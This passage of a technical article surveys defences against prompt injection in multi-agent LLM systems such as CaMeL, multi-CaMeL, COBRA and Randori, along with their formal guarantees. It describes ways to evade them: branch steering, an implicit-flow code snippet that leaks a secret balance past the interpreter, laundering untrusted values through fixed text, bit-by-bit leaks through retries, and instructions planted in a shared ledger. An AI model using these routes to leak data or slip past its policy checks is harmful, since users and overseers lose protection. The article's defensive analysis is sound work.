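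Zingrillo and colleagues recommend fixing in advance what each branch may do. Their system, COBRA, records the websites, tools and values permitted for each branch, and ordinary software checks outgoing requests against that record. No attack in their benchmark succeeded, and COBRA completed 97% of clean tasks. But the same team designed both the defence and the attacks, and COBRA doesn't check whether a branch's condition is true or limit how often a permitted action happens. In the invoice run, COBRA could restrict payments to registered accounts, but a misleading reminder might still lead the agent to pay the printer twice.

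A developer can apply the same idea without new software by asking, for each branch, what would happen if an attacker chose it. A branch that pays a new account when an email mentions a change of bank is unsafe, but one that stops and asks the user is safe, although an attacker could use it to delay a payment.

### Dependencies that the interpreter misses

The argument for multi-CaMeL assumes that the interpreter notices whenever a message depends on a tool's output. Garby and colleagues found cases in which CaMeL's interpreter misses a dependency. Suppose the account balance is secret and a program contains these lines:

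```
low = True
high = True
if balance > 10000: low = False
if low: high = False
if high: send_email(outsider, "High balance")
```

If the balance is £20,000, the third line runs and the interpreter marks `low` as secret. The fourth line then changes nothing, so `high` keeps its public label, although it is still true only because the balance is high. The interpreter allows the email to be sent, and the outsider learns something about the balance. *PolicySniff* (2026), a paper on leaks through shared hardware, notes that CaMeL's strict mode tracks dependencies through conditions and that this handles the indirect leaks in CaMeL's own paper. This example still gets through because the interpreter can't label a change on a branch it never runs.

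Peters-Gill and colleagues accept that multi-CaMeL inherits this flaw. It probably matters less for hidden instructions than for secrets. A missed condition would usually let an attacker choose between two messages the planning model had already written, but not insert a new one. The program could copy an email's text into a message this way only by rebuilding the text piece by piece through conditions, and an uncompromised planning model has no reason to write such a program.

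Garby and colleagues also report a flaw in CaMeL that could be more serious: inserting an untrusted value into a piece of fixed text makes the value trusted. The planner in the job-applicant example built its order this way, so an interpreter with this flaw could miss the case that multi-CaMeL exists to prevent. Peters-Gill and colleagues don't discuss the flaw. They recorded no successful attacks, but that doesn't show whether their interpreter has it, because they also told the planning models to put tool results in the variables, and the models may have done so. A developer adopting multi-CaMeL should test this case directly.

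The third problem is CaMeL's retry loop, which runs outside the interpreter and tries again when a program fails. Whether a policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal one bit, and enough attempts can reveal the whole secret. Multi-CaMeL doesn't retry failed programs, which avoids this leak but further reduces the number of tasks it completes.

### Stronger guarantees and what they rule out

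To close these gaps, Garby and colleagues built a small programming language for agents. They proved that it satisfies a form of noninterference, the principle that data an observer isn't allowed to see can't affect what they do see. For trust labels, this means that changing an outsider's text can't change any output the system labels as trusted. Ordinary noninterference compares single results, but language models give varying answers, so this form compares the probabilities of each result. It still allows hidden data to influence whether a program finishes.

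That exception has a limit. If d₁ and d₂ are the probabilities that two such runs never finish, then

difference between the visible results ≤ (d₁ + d₂) / 2

With 2% and 4%, for example, the probability of any visible outcome can differ by at most three percentage points. The proof assistant Lean checked the theorem, which covers every program in the language.

This rules out branch steering where it would affect trusted outputs, but it also rules out much useful work, such as paying an invoice, because the payment has to depend on the invoice. The language therefore has a command, which Garby and colleagues call endorsement, that marks an untrusted value as trusted. Their agent, Randori, can use it in its programs. With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 36 of the 48 banking runs, twice as many as CaMeL with policies on.

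Across three models, only two of 1,296 attacks on Randori succeeded, both on the same task. The user had asked the agent to pay a bill in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents, which is essentially the caterer fraud. The proof still holds because the agent had chosen to trust the file, and tracking where a bill came from can't show whether it is genuine.

Noninterference would forbid even a calendar assistant from telling strangers when its user is free, so Dongol instead compares the agent with an imaginary twin that runs the same plan but never obeys untrusted text. The agent is secure if an injection reveals nothing that the twin wouldn't also reveal on some input. For agents with a fixed plan, Dongol proves that it is enough to withdraw every tool an injection could call, provided the tools are withdrawn before the first untrusted read and never restored, and each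 injection makes only one call. In the invoice run, the assistant would lose the ability to pay before reading any invoice. The work also leaves out multi-agent systems and attacks that cause harm without revealing anything.

### Shared memory and agents without a parent

Multi-CaMeL's proof covers only trees of agents that communicate through calls and replies. Peters-Gill and colleagues think it could extend to an agent with several parents if each new parent started a fresh session. An agent that remembered earlier sessions could carry untrusted text from one parent's work into another's. Peters-Gill and colleagues leave shared memory, message queues, loops and agents that communicate as peers to future work.

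This excludes many of the systems where attacks have worked. Google's agents communicated through comments on GitHub, the poisoned pipeline used shared state, and the OpenClaw worm spread through chat and instruction files. Magentic-One has a planner, but the planner reads its agents' reports and revises the plan, which CaMeL's planning model must never do.

The proof also doesn't cover the invoice assistant, because all three agents write to the ledger. If a planning model reads the ledger, a supplier name or status note containing hostile instructions could reach the model without passing through any message. To extend the protection, the developer would have to treat each ledger entry as a tool's output, store its labels with it, and let planning models see only fields limited to a fixed set of values, such as "paid" or "unpaid". Even then, an attacker who changed "unpaid" to "paid" could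 stop a supplier from getting its money.
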